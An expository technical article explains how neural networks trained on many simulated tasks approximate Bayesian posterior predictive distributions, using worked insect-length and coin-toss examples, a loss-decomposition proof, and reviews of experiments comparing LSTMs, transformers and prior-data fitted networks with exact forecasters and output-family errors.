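# Neural networks trained across many tasks to approximate Bayesian prediction, compared with variational inference and MCMC

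## Bayesian prediction and learning across tasks

Bayesian prediction is a method of forecasting the next observation from earlier ones. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible explanation, updates these probabilities using the data, and averages the explanations' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities. Exact calculation is usually infeasible outside a few textbook cases, so statisticians rely on approximations. The two standard families are variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), and both normally start from scratch with each dataset.

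Researchers can also approximate Bayesian prediction by training a neural network on a very large number of small datasets, each from a different source, until it predicts a held-back observation nearly as well as the full Bayesian calculation would. The trained network then makes predictions for a new dataset in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, with no further training. How close it comes to the exact answer, and whether it needs less computation than variational inference or MCMC, depends on the training data, the network and the form of its output.

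### A worked example

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains the Bayesian calculation using the example of a biologist who has discovered a new insect species and measured three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. The biologist wants to predict the length of the next one. The species is the *task*, a single process that generates data.

The calculation needs assumptions. Write N(m, s²) for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Lengths within a species follow N(μ, 2²), where the biologist knows the spread of 2 cm but not the species mean μ. Across all insect species, the means follow N(10, 3²). This distribution over species means is the *prior*, the probabilities the biologist assigns to values of μ before measuring anything. The *likelihood* is the probability of the measured lengths for a given value of μ. Bayes' theorem multiplies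 the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

p(μ | data) = p(data | μ) p(μ) / ∫ p(data | μ) p(μ) dμ

The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over μ after seeing the data. Because all the distributions are normal, the precisions (inverse variances) add. The prior contributes 1/9 and each of the three specimens contributes 1/4, for a total of about 0.861. The posterior variance is the inverse of that, 1.16, which gives a standard deviation of 1.08 cm. The posterior mean is an average of the specimen mean, 14.33 cm, and the prior mean, 10 cm, weighted by their shares of the total precision, 87% and 13%. This gives 13.77 cm, so the posterior for the species mean is N(13.77, 1.08²).

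The biologist wanted a forecast for the next insect, though, and that takes one more step. For each possible μ, take the distribution of lengths it implies, and average these distributions with the posterior as weights:

p(next | data) = ∫ p(next | μ) p(μ | data) dμ

This is the *posterior predictive distribution*, here N(13.77, 2.27²). Of its variance of 5.16, 4 is noise, the ordinary variation between insects of one species, which would remain even if the biologist measured thousands of them. The other 1.16 is uncertainty about the species' mean length, which shrinks with every specimen measured. A biologist who treated 13.77 cm as the known mean would leave out this uncertainty and expect 95% of insects to fall between 9.9 and 17.7 cm, whereas the Bayesian range is 9.3 to 18.2 cm.

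Most applications also have inputs. In a regression problem, each observation is a pair (x, y), the task is an unknown relation between x and y, and the forecast is for y at a new x. The Bayesian forecast is still an average of the forecasts of all candidate relations, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### Scoring a forecast

*Log loss* is a score for comparing forecasters. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 on every coin toss, using natural logarithms. For continuous quantities such as length, probability density replaces probability.

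Suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this has an average log loss of 0.61, while one who keeps predicting 0.5 has an average of 0.69. The gap of 0.08 is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), written KL(p||q), which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, and the methods compared here do not all minimise the divergence in the same direction.

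Log loss also measures the two kinds of spread in the insect forecast. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compare the exact Bayesian forecast with that of an imaginary oracle that is told the task, here the value of μ. Noise affects both forecasts, but the Bayesian forecaster must also infer the species from the *context*, the observations available from that one task. For the insects, the average difference in log loss is as follows.

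| Specimens measured | Uncertainty about the species mean (standard deviation, cm) | Spread of the forecast (standard deviation, cm) | Extra log loss compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.61 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 2.60 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2.27 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 2.03 | 0.02 |

The posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected log loss of any forecast that uses the same data, which makes it the natural benchmark for a trained network. Averaged over species from this prior, no method can have a smaller gap from the oracle than the one in the last column. A network whose average loss after three specimens is 0.13 higher than the oracle's is therefore predicting as well as the data allow.

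### When the integrals have no solution

The insect calculation is short because a normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior. Few combinations are so convenient. With this likelihood, an exponential prior on the mean length gives a normal curve cut off at zero, which is still manageable, although Binz and colleagues suggest that such a prior would rule out an exact formula. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) has a better example of a prior that does rule one out. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. If the user fixes its settings, such as how smooth the functions are, the predictive distribution has an exact formula. In practice, users rarely know the right settings, so they put a prior on those too, and the predictive distribution no longer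 has an exact formula.

A computer can approximate an integral by evaluating the integrand on a grid, but this is only practical for a few unknowns. With 100 grid points per unknown, an integral over one unknown takes 100 evaluations, and an integral over ten takes 10²⁰. Even a small Bayesian neural network has hundreds of unknown weights.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a normal distribution in which the parameters are independent. An optimiser adjusts this distribution until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows, usually measured by KL divergence. The method is fast, but the simple form can misrepresent the posterior however long the optimiser runs.

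MCMC generates a long chain of parameter values, each depending on the one before. In the long run, values appear in the chain in proportion to their posterior probability, so averaging the predictions made with these values approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Müller and colleagues describe MCMC as accurate but sometimes very slow.

Variational inference and MCMC both approximate the posterior first and then derive the forecast from it. Both also have to start again for each new dataset, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes as a central obstacle to using Bayesian methods in practice. This may not matter much for one important dataset, but *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) points to fields such as astrophysics and genomics, where analysts have thousands or millions of similar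 problems to solve.

### Paying for inference in advance

One remedy is to reuse earlier computation. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, begin with the simplest version, which stores each posterior in case the same data turn up again. Exact repeats are rare, so storage alone saves little computation. A neural network can do better by learning the general mapping from data to answer, so that training on some datasets helps with similar ones. This is called *amortised inference* because the computation spent on training is spread over all the datasets the network is later used on. Some amortised networks output an approximate posterior over the parameters. The networks discussed here output the posterior predictive distribution directly, without computing a posterior over the parameters.

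Such a network can be trained for the insect problem using only simulated data. A program draws a species mean from N(10, 3²), then draws four lengths from that species. The network receives the first three as context and outputs a forecast for the fourth, perhaps as a mean and a standard deviation. The program computes the log loss on the fourth length, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with another simulated species. Binz and colleagues implement the whole procedure in about 30 lines of code.

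This slow adjustment of weights across many tasks is the *outer loop*. The program draws its species from the *training prior*, a distribution that acts as the prior in Bayes' theorem. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When the biologist enters 16, 12 and 15, a well-trained network returns something close to 13.77 and 2.27. Adapting to one task in this way is the *inner loop*. It consists only of processing the context, so the network "learns" about the new species through its internal activity.

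A network that reached the lowest possible log loss in the outer loop would be *Bayes-optimal*, meaning optimal on average over the training prior. It could still do badly on one unusual species, and Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee good predictions for insects whose mean lengths follow a different distribution.

### Learning the whole procedure

Meta-learning means training across tasks so that later learning goes better. Binz and colleagues list methods that learn the hyperparameters of an ordinary training algorithm (such as its step size), the starting weights of a network, a prior for a conventional probabilistic model, or an entire learning algorithm. Only the last kind is relevant here, because it is the only one in which the training replaces Bayesian inference itself.

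Learning starting weights is the method most easily confused with training a network across tasks to approximate Bayesian prediction. Its outer loop searches for weights from which a few steps of gradient descent give good results on a new task. Griffiths and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, this amounts to learning the mean of a normal prior over the weights, so the method has a Bayesian interpretation. But its inner loop is gradient descent, which a human designer chose in advance, and it produces a single best estimate of the weights.

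In the insect example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, its guess at the species mean, which starts at the learned value of 10. One gradient step on the average squared error moves the guess some fraction of the way towards the specimens' average of 14.33. A fraction of 0.87 takes it to 13.77, the posterior mean. With only one specimen, however, the right fraction is 0.69, so a fixed step size cannot suit both cases. The final guess also leaves out the uncertainty about the species mean, which widened the forecast's standard deviation from 2 to 2.27 cm. A network that learns the whole procedure can learn from its training tasks both how far to move the guess and how uncertain to be, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue on theoretical grounds in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

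### From recurrent networks to prior-data fitted networks

The idea that a network can adapt with its weights fixed is older than the Bayesian account of it. The early examples were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, trace the idea to Cotter and Conwell in 1990. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on related regression problems and, at each step, gave it the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. After training, the network improved within each new problem although its weights no longer changed.

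Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, applied the method to problems of choice. In their simplest test, they trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, for 100 pulls per bandit, and then froze its weights. On new bandits, the network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is the Bayes-optimal strategy for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would have done somewhat worse. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined the computations of networks trained on prediction and bandit tasks. They found that the networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal solution and were similar enough to it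 in computational structure that each could approximately simulate the other.

Recurrent networks suit data that arrive in sequence. For unordered observations, *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo et al., 2018) framed the problem as predicting a function's values at new points from its values at observed ones. In 2021, Müller and colleagues introduced the *prior-data fitted network* (PFN). They used a transformer, an architecture in which the representation of each data point draws on those of the others, and removed the part that encodes order. They generated all the training data from a prior they chose. Because they knew the prior, they could check in simple cases whether the network's predictions matched the Bayesian ones.

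The approach has since spread furthest in tabular data, such as spreadsheets and databases. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the first TabPFN model handled about 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. The third, released in May 2026, handles a million rows with up to 200 columns and is still pretrained only on synthetic datasets. Amazon released a rival in November 2026. Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026) attributes that model's lead among single models on TabArena, a standard benchmark, to a broader mix of synthetic training data.

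Success on such benchmarks is evidence that the networks predict well on real tables. It is much weaker evidence that they reproduce the Bayesian prediction for their training prior, because nobody can compute that prediction for the complicated priors these models use. In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues called the direct evidence on this point surprisingly thin. They set out to measure how far a network's predictions are from the Bayesian prediction, using a simpler prior for which a long MCMC run can provide the reference.

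## Why training on many tasks produces Bayesian predictions

During training, the network receives only simulated observations and a score, not formulas for the prior, likelihood or posterior. Its predictions can still approach the Bayesian ones because training reduces average log loss, which the posterior predictive distribution minimizes. The short algebraic proof depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail in practice.

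### The training algorithm

The training loop for the insect problem works for any problem that a program can simulate. The program draws a task from the training prior, draws a small dataset from that task and hides one outcome. The network predicts the hidden outcome from the rest of the dataset. The program then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the log loss (a gradient step), which in practice is averaged over a batch of tasks. The loss depends only on the observations, so the network is never given the coin or species that produced them.

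Researchers differ in how many predictions they take from each dataset. Ortega and colleagues train a recurrent network to predict every item in a sequence from the items before it. Ten coin tosses therefore give ten predictions, with contexts of zero to nine tosses, and the ten log losses add up to the log loss on the whole sequence. Müller and colleagues treat each dataset as an unordered set, split it at random into a context and several held-out points, and train the network to predict each held-out point from the context alone. Because the context size varies, one network learns to handle many sizes.

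Müller and colleagues stress that the method requires only a program that can draw samples. It doesn't need a formula for the probability of a dataset under each task, which variational inference and MCMC normally need. Simulation also provides fresh data at every training step, so the network has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

### What the loss measures

Write t for the task, D for the context, y for the hidden outcome and q(y | D) for the probability that the network gives to y. In a regression problem, D includes the input at which the network must predict. Training tries to minimise

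L(q) = E[ −log q(y | D) ]

where the expectation E averages over everything the program draws at random: the task, the context and the outcome. The task doesn't appear inside the brackets. Averaging over it leaves only the frequencies with which contexts and outcomes occur together, and among all simulated datasets with a given context, the outcome y occurs with probability

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | t, D) p(t | D) dt

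This is the posterior predictive distribution. Now add and subtract log p(y | D) inside the expectation:

L(q) = E[ −log p(y | D) ] + E[ log p(y | D) − log q(y | D) ]

The first term is the average log loss of an exact Bayesian forecaster, which no change to the network's weights can affect. The second term, for any one context, is the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the network's. Therefore

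L(q) = constant + E[ KL( p(· | D) || q(· | D) ) ]

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the loss is lowest when the network's prediction equals the posterior predictive distribution for every context that the training prior can produce. (Strictly, it may differ on contexts that have probability zero.)

The second term is the network's *amortisation error*, its average shortfall from exact Bayesian prediction. It is measured in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, so an error of 0.04 nats means the network's average log loss is 0.04 nats higher than the exact forecaster's. The divergence is a forward KL, which means the Bayesian forecast comes first, so the error is large when the network gives very little probability to an outcome that happens fairly often.

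Binz and colleagues credit the underlying theorem to John Aitchison, who proved it in 1975 for forecasts of any kind. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues connected it to neural network training by showing that the training loop minimises a sampled version of the expected log loss. Müller and colleagues then showed that, for datasets with inputs, the loss equals an expected KL divergence plus a constant. They added that if any setting of the weights reproduces the Bayesian prediction exactly, the weights with the lowest loss do too.

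### Why the network need not compute a posterior

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. A program draws a coin, tosses it twice and hides the second toss. The expected counts in 1,000 such sequences are as follows.

| Coin's chance of heads | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
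|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Both coins together | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |

The network's training data correspond to the bottom row. About 500 sequences start with heads, and 340 of those continue with heads. If the network assigns probability q to heads after a first head, its total log loss on these sequences is −340 log q − 160 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 340/500 = 0.68.

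Bayes' theorem gives the same number in more steps. Of the 500 sequences that start with heads, 400 come from the 0.8 coin, so after one head the posterior probability of that coin is 0.8. The predicted probability that the next toss is heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This calculation uses the two upper rows, which separate the sequences by coin. The bottom row is the sum of those two, so it already averages over the coins, and a network can fit it without working out the probability of either coin.

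Ortega and colleagues call such training data "Bayes-filtered". The program draws the coin, then tosses it, and never applies Bayes' theorem. Yet among all the sequences that begin with a given context, the next toss follows the posterior predictive distribution.

Predicting with only the likelier coin's bias, 0.8, raises the average log loss on the second toss from 0.627 to 0.667 nats. The likelier coin is the right one 80% of the time, but this method leaves out the 20% chance that it is the other coin. It therefore gives heads a probability of 80%, when heads follow 68% of the time.

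With one toss of context, a table of frequencies would do as well as a neural network. With 20 tosses there are about a million possible contexts, and with hundreds no program could simulate each context even once. The network has to find regularities that let it treat many contexts alike, and the quality of the approximation depends on how well it does this.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that test tasks come from the training prior. Suppose the two-coin network is tested on a fair coin. After one head, it still predicts heads with probability 0.68, and its average log loss on the second toss is 0.76, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5. More tosses don't solve the problem, because the training prior doesn't include fair coins. The optimal forecast under that prior keeps swinging between values near 0.2 and 0.8, depending on whether there have been more tails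 or more heads.

Adding context cannot always make up for a mismatched prior. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then looked for a prefix, a short series of inputs placed before the tosses, that would make the predictions optimal for the mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. None of their prefixes achieved this, although retraining all the weights did. Theory predicts this failure because extra observations concentrate the posterior around a single bias, while the mixture has two possible biases.

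What the network learns to predict also depends on the loss. If it outputs a single number and training minimises the squared error, the optimum is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. For the next insect this would be 13.77 cm, with no indication of the spread. Accuracy depends only on which outcome gets the higher probability, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 after a first head score the same. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a classification task in which a transformer was right 83.0% of the time, against 84.0% for an oracle that knew the task's parameters. The transformer's scores ranked the cases in almost the same order as the exact likelihood ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but their linear correlation with the logarithm of that ratio was only 0.60. Near-optimal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network's probabilities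 are right.

The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the Bayesian prediction. A network whose output is always a single normal distribution cannot express a forecast with two peaks, and a small network may be unable to compute the Bayesian prediction even when its output could express it. In either case, training can at best find the prediction with the smallest average forward KL among those the network can produce. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that the theorem identifies the best prediction function without showing that any particular architecture can represent or learn it.

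Finally, gradient descent on a limited number of simulated tasks may not reach the weights that give exact Bayesian predictions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the squared difference between a transformer's predictions and exact Bayesian ones on problems with known solutions. The difference generally shrank as the number of training tasks or the length of the contexts grew.

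However, more training tasks do not always bring a network closer to the optimum for its training prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) discusses experiments in which every training task comes from a fixed list. The optimal forecaster would consider only the tasks on that list, but once the list is long enough, trained transformers predict as if tasks came from the broader distribution that the researchers used to compile it. These transformers are suboptimal for their training prior, although they may predict better than the optimal forecaster on tasks that were never on the list.

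Even when all four assumptions hold, the network is optimal only on average over tasks. Suppose half of the coins land heads with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. On the second toss, a forecaster who always predicts heads with probability 0.8 has an expected log loss of 0.50 on the first kind of coin and 1.33 on the second. The Bayesian forecaster's expected loss is 0.63 on both kinds, which is lower on average but higher on the coins that favor heads.

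The average error can also be low when errors on rare tasks are large. If a network is 1 nat worse than the exact forecaster on one task in a thousand and matches it on the rest, its amortisation error is 0.001 nats. A user who cares mostly about unusual cases should measure the error on those separately.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A trained network adapts to a task through its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the context. In a recurrent network, one set of activations serves as a memory. Write x for the latest observation and m for the memory. At each step the network computes

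new m = g(x, old m)

and derives its next prediction from the result. Training determines the function g, and afterwards only m changes from one observation to the next.

To predict optimally, the memory must hold a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the context that leads to the same predictions as the full context would. For the two coins, one number is enough: d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The odds are therefore 4^d to 1, and the probability of heads on the next toss is

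(0.8 × 4^d + 0.2) / (4^d + 1)

A context of 20 tosses can be any of about a million sequences, but d can take only 21 values, so a network that computes d can make good predictions for sequences that were not in its training data.

The summary of the tosses that the network needs depends on the training prior. Under the two-coin prior, the difference d between heads and tails is enough. It is 1 both after a single head and after two heads and a tail, and the prediction is 0.68 each time. If a coin's bias is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the Bayesian probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). This gives 0.67 after a single head and 0.60 after two heads and a tail, so the network needs both counts.

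Ortega and colleagues represent the exact forecaster for coins of unknown bias as a network of states, one for each combination of the number of heads and tails so far. Each toss moves the forecaster to a neighbouring state. Heads followed by tails leads to the same state as tails followed by heads, so the states form a lattice. They trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most, the result closely resembled the lattice. In 2025, Genewein and colleagues found a similar pattern in both an LSTM and a transformer trained on sequences of 100 tosses. One main direction corresponded to the number of tosses so far, and the other to the ratio of heads to tails.

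*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) proved that a model without memory of earlier observations cannot in general approach the Bayesian prediction, however large the model is. For the two coins, the best such a model can do is predict 0.5 every time.

A transformer keeps the whole context available while computing its prediction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if there are finitely many possible tasks and a transformer's activations already encode the posterior probability of each, two more transformer blocks are enough to approximate the Bayesian prediction. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, so it shows that a transformer can represent this last stage of the calculation, but not whether training leads to those weights.

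Log loss doesn't reward a network for keeping its summary of the data as short as possible. A network may store "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" differently and still make the same correct prediction from both. This complicates attempts to find the Bayesian calculation inside a trained network.

### Early comparisons with exact Bayesian forecasters

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues made the first targeted comparison of trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions. They used 14 problems with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network had to predict the next observation, and in the other four it had to choose between two slot machines. The prediction problems involved coin tosses, draws from three categories, and exponentially or normally distributed quantities, each with a prior that gives simple update formulas. Each sequence had 20 steps. The researchers trained ten LSTMs per problem,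 each from different random starting weights.

On the prediction problems, they gave the network and the exact forecaster the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their predictions over the 20 steps. For the slot machines they compared rewards, since several strategies can be equally good. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same solution, as the theorem suggests they should when the network is large enough and training succeeds.

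In their second test, the researchers trained a small additional network to translate the LSTM's memory into the exact forecaster's sufficient statistics, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked whether each system produced the right output when given the other's translated internal state.

Translating the LSTM's states into the exact forecaster's states worked very well, which means the LSTM's memory contained the information that Bayesian prediction requires. Translating in the opposite direction was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM storing more than it needs. The exact forecaster has a single state for "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads", but the LSTM may have two, in which case the exact forecaster's state isn't enough to tell which one the LSTM was in.

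Untrained LSTMs served as a control, and their states often matched the exact forecaster's about as closely as those of trained LSTMs, especially in the slot-machine problems. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give every history its own state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network has learned nothing. The outputs are better evidence of learning than the states, because an untrained network contains the information but doesn't use it to predict correctly.

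Mikulik and colleagues also tested networks without a recurrent memory, which received only a window of recent observations. Performance was much worse with short windows. Extending the window to the whole sequence restored almost all of the lost performance on some problems, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. This agrees with the theorem's requirement that the network be able to represent the answer.

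### Sources that switch without notice

In the 2020 experiments, researchers reset the network's memory at the start of each task, so the network never had to detect a change. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues used sequences in which the task could change without any signal. Each sequence contained 256 coin flips, and the coin could be replaced at any point by one with a different bias.

This makes exact prediction much harder. After a long run of mostly heads, five tails in a row may be chance or a sign that the coin has been switched. A Bayesian forecaster has to consider every possible arrangement of switches, weight each by its posterior probability and average the predictions. A sequence of 256 tosses has 255 places where a switch could occur, so there are 2²⁵⁵ possible arrangements. For certain priors over switches, however, some algorithms can compute the exact average efficiently,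 and Genewein and colleagues used two of them as benchmarks.

Under one benchmark's prior, a sequence has a switch at its midpoint with probability one half, each resulting half has a switch at its own midpoint with the same probability, and so on. The other benchmark averages over all possible arrangements using a different prior. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers and recurrent networks with an added memory stack on sequences from each prior. They trained ten copies of each from different random starting weights and tested them on 10,000 new sequences.

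With the second prior, every network of every type matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. With the midpoint prior, the best copy of each type came close to the optimum, although the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error. The typical copy was sometimes worse than the best one. Since copies of one type differ only in how training went, this difference shows how much performance can depend on whether training finds good weights. When switches occurred at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as an algorithm given the time of each switch.

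These results extend the earlier ones to problems whose exact algorithms are far more complicated than counting heads and tails. The networks learned the assumptions of their training prior so closely that their errors grew on sequences longer than those in training. But researchers can run this kind of test only when an efficient exact solution exists, and then nobody needs a network to approximate it. Success in these tests makes success on harder problems more plausible, but the tests don't measure how well the networks do on those problems.

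In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues extended the comparison to sources where the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols. Their largest LSTM and transformer matched the optimal algorithm, while smaller versions did worse.

### Recent tests of transformers

In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely small transformers can match exact Bayesian predictions. In one task, a program pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs at random and reveals the pairs one at a time. The Bayesian forecast for a new input gives equal probability to every output that hasn't yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so a network cannot succeed by memorising them.

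A transformer with 2.7 million weights came within 0.0008 nats of the exact forecast on new inputs. In a second task, a system moves at random among five hidden states, emitting a symbol at each step. The network receives the system's probabilities at the start and has to infer the current state from the symbols. The difference on this task was about 0.0001 nats. Both figures are KL divergences with the network's prediction first, the opposite order from the training loss, so they aren't strictly amortisation errors.

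The result for a continuous quantity was less precise. In a regression problem with three unknown coefficients and six observations, another transformer's forecast had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact forecast. That is nearly as large as the 0.04 nats lost by assuming the likelier of the two coins. The approximation is still good, and much better than that of a simple feedforward network of similar size, which had a divergence of 0.22 nats, but it doesn't support the paper's broader description of such inference as exact.

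Agarwal and colleagues also found that an LSTM did as well as the transformer on the pairing task, where the network only needs to record which outputs have appeared. On the hidden-state task, the LSTM's average error in the entropy (the spread) of the forecast was 0.41 bits, compared with 0.05 for a transformer of similar size. They conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot update beliefs about something that changes.

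That conclusion seems too general, since the LSTMs in the 2023 experiments matched exact forecasters on coins that changed without notice. Unlike the coin task, the hidden-state task gives the network new transition probabilities with every sequence, which it has to use in each update. The LSTM may have failed because of that extra demand or because of how it was trained.

Studies of transformers' internal workings have been less conclusive than comparisons of their predictions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) studied 15 transformers whose average log loss was about 0.02 nats per symbol above the Bayesian optimum, partly because training stopped once a network came within a chosen tolerance. A linear formula applied to the networks' activations explained between 78% and 93% of the variation in the exact Bayesian forecast, depending on the difficulty of the task. However, this approach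 worked about as well on untrained transformers, and a formula that used only the last four symbols often did better.

Like the untrained LSTMs, the control shows that activations can contain the information needed for a Bayesian forecast simply because they preserve the input. To show that a network uses this information, researchers have to change the activations or remove parts of the network and measure the effect on its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer of the pairing transformer increased its error more than tenfold. Every layer therefore contributes to the accurate forecast, though the experiment doesn't establish that each one carries out a step of Bayes' theorem.

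## Errors from the chosen form of the predictive distribution

A network outputs a list of numbers, and its designer decides how those numbers define a distribution. In the insect example, they are the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The *output family* is the set of distributions the network's output can define. If the posterior predictive distribution is outside this set, the network cannot reproduce it with any weights.

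Binz and colleagues say that meta-learned inference is approximate because the designer has to choose a form for the predictive distribution, and the true distribution may have a different one. In a footnote they concede that a very flexible form, such as a mixture of normal distributions or a histogram with narrow bins, would reduce the error. How much the choice matters depends on the problem, and in some problems it doesn't matter.

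### Problems where the form adds no error

When the outcome is one of k categories, the usual output is a *softmax*. The network produces one number per category, z₁ to z_k, and the probability of category i is

exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The network can express any list of positive probabilities by setting each z_i to the logarithm of the corresponding probability. A softmax can't output a probability of exactly zero, but it can get so close that the loss is negligible. The near-exact transformer in Agarwal and colleagues' pairing task had to assign a near-zero probability to every output that had already appeared.

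Müller and colleagues use a softmax for problems with several classes and a sigmoid, its one-number equivalent, for problems with two. The form of the output therefore adds no error in coin tosses or any other classification problem, even when the prior is so complicated that nobody can write down the posterior.

The insect model has continuous outcomes, but the chosen form adds no error there either, because the exact forecast is a normal distribution for every possible set of specimens. Any error in a network trained on this problem therefore comes from the network or its training.

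Binz and colleagues make their point while discussing problems in which exact inference is intractable, but the difficulty of the integrals does not determine the shape of the predictive distribution. A two-class problem with a neural-network prior has intractable integrals but no error from the chosen form of the output. Conversely, a predictive distribution with a simple formula can be far from every member of the output family.

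### The best normal distribution

Suppose the output is a normal distribution and the true forecast p is not. Write M and V for the mean and variance of p, and let the network output N(m, v). Its expected log loss is

E[ −log q(y) ] = ½ log(2πv) + E[(y − m)²] / (2v) = ½ log(2πv) + (V + (M − m)²) / (2v)

The mean m appears only in the squared term, which is smallest when m = M. With that term gone, the derivative with respect to v is 1/(2v) − V/(2v²), which is zero at v = V. The best normal distribution therefore has the true mean and the true variance, which is called *moment matching*. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) gives the same derivation for several outcomes at once, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) proves that the minimum is unique in the related case of a normal approximation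 to the posterior over parameters.

The output depends only on the mean and variance of p. Two forecasts that match in both give the same output, even if one is symmetric and the other has a long right tail.

Bruinsma, Requeima and colleagues (2021), in *The Gaussian Neural Process*, turn this into an exact division of the error. For any normal output q,

KL(p || q) = KL(p || N(M, V)) + KL(N(M, V) || q)

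Training can reduce the second term to zero by finding the right mean and variance. The first term doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The first term is easy to calculate because it equals the entropy (average log loss under the distribution itself) of N(M, V) minus the entropy of p. In Hülskamp and colleagues' terms, it belongs to the *approximation error*, the part of the amortisation error that shrinks only when the designer enlarges the set of functions the network can represent.

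### A forecast with two peaks

Suppose each task has a mean of −3 or 3, with equal probability, and observations vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. Before the first observation, the Bayesian forecast is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). The mixture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, of which 1 is noise and 9 comes from not knowing which mean applies. The best normal output is therefore N(0, 10).

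The entropy of N(0, 10) is 2.57 nats and that of the mixture is 2.11, so using the normal form adds 0.46 nats to the expected loss. For comparison, the optimal forecaster for the insects loses 0.13 nats relative to the oracle because it has data from only three specimens.

| | True forecast | Best normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Density at 0 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| Density at 3 | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Probability of an outcome between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 24.8% |

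The normal forecast has its peak at 0, where outcomes are rare, and gives the region around it about eleven times its true probability. A user who took the most likely value as a prediction would choose a number that almost never occurs. Still, every other normal distribution does worse on average. N(3, 1) describes half of the outcomes perfectly but gives almost no probability to the other half, and its forward KL is 8.3 nats. (With the KL divergence reversed, as in variational inference, the ranking changes and N(3, 1) beats N(0, 10).)

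More simulated tasks, a larger network or a better optimiser would only bring the output closer to N(0, 10). More context, however, can remove the problem. After one observation x, the odds in favour of the mean 3 are e^(6x) to 1, so a single observation is nearly always enough to identify the mean, and the average error due to the normal form falls from 0.46 to about 0.004 nats. An average over many context sizes can therefore hide a large error at the smallest ones.

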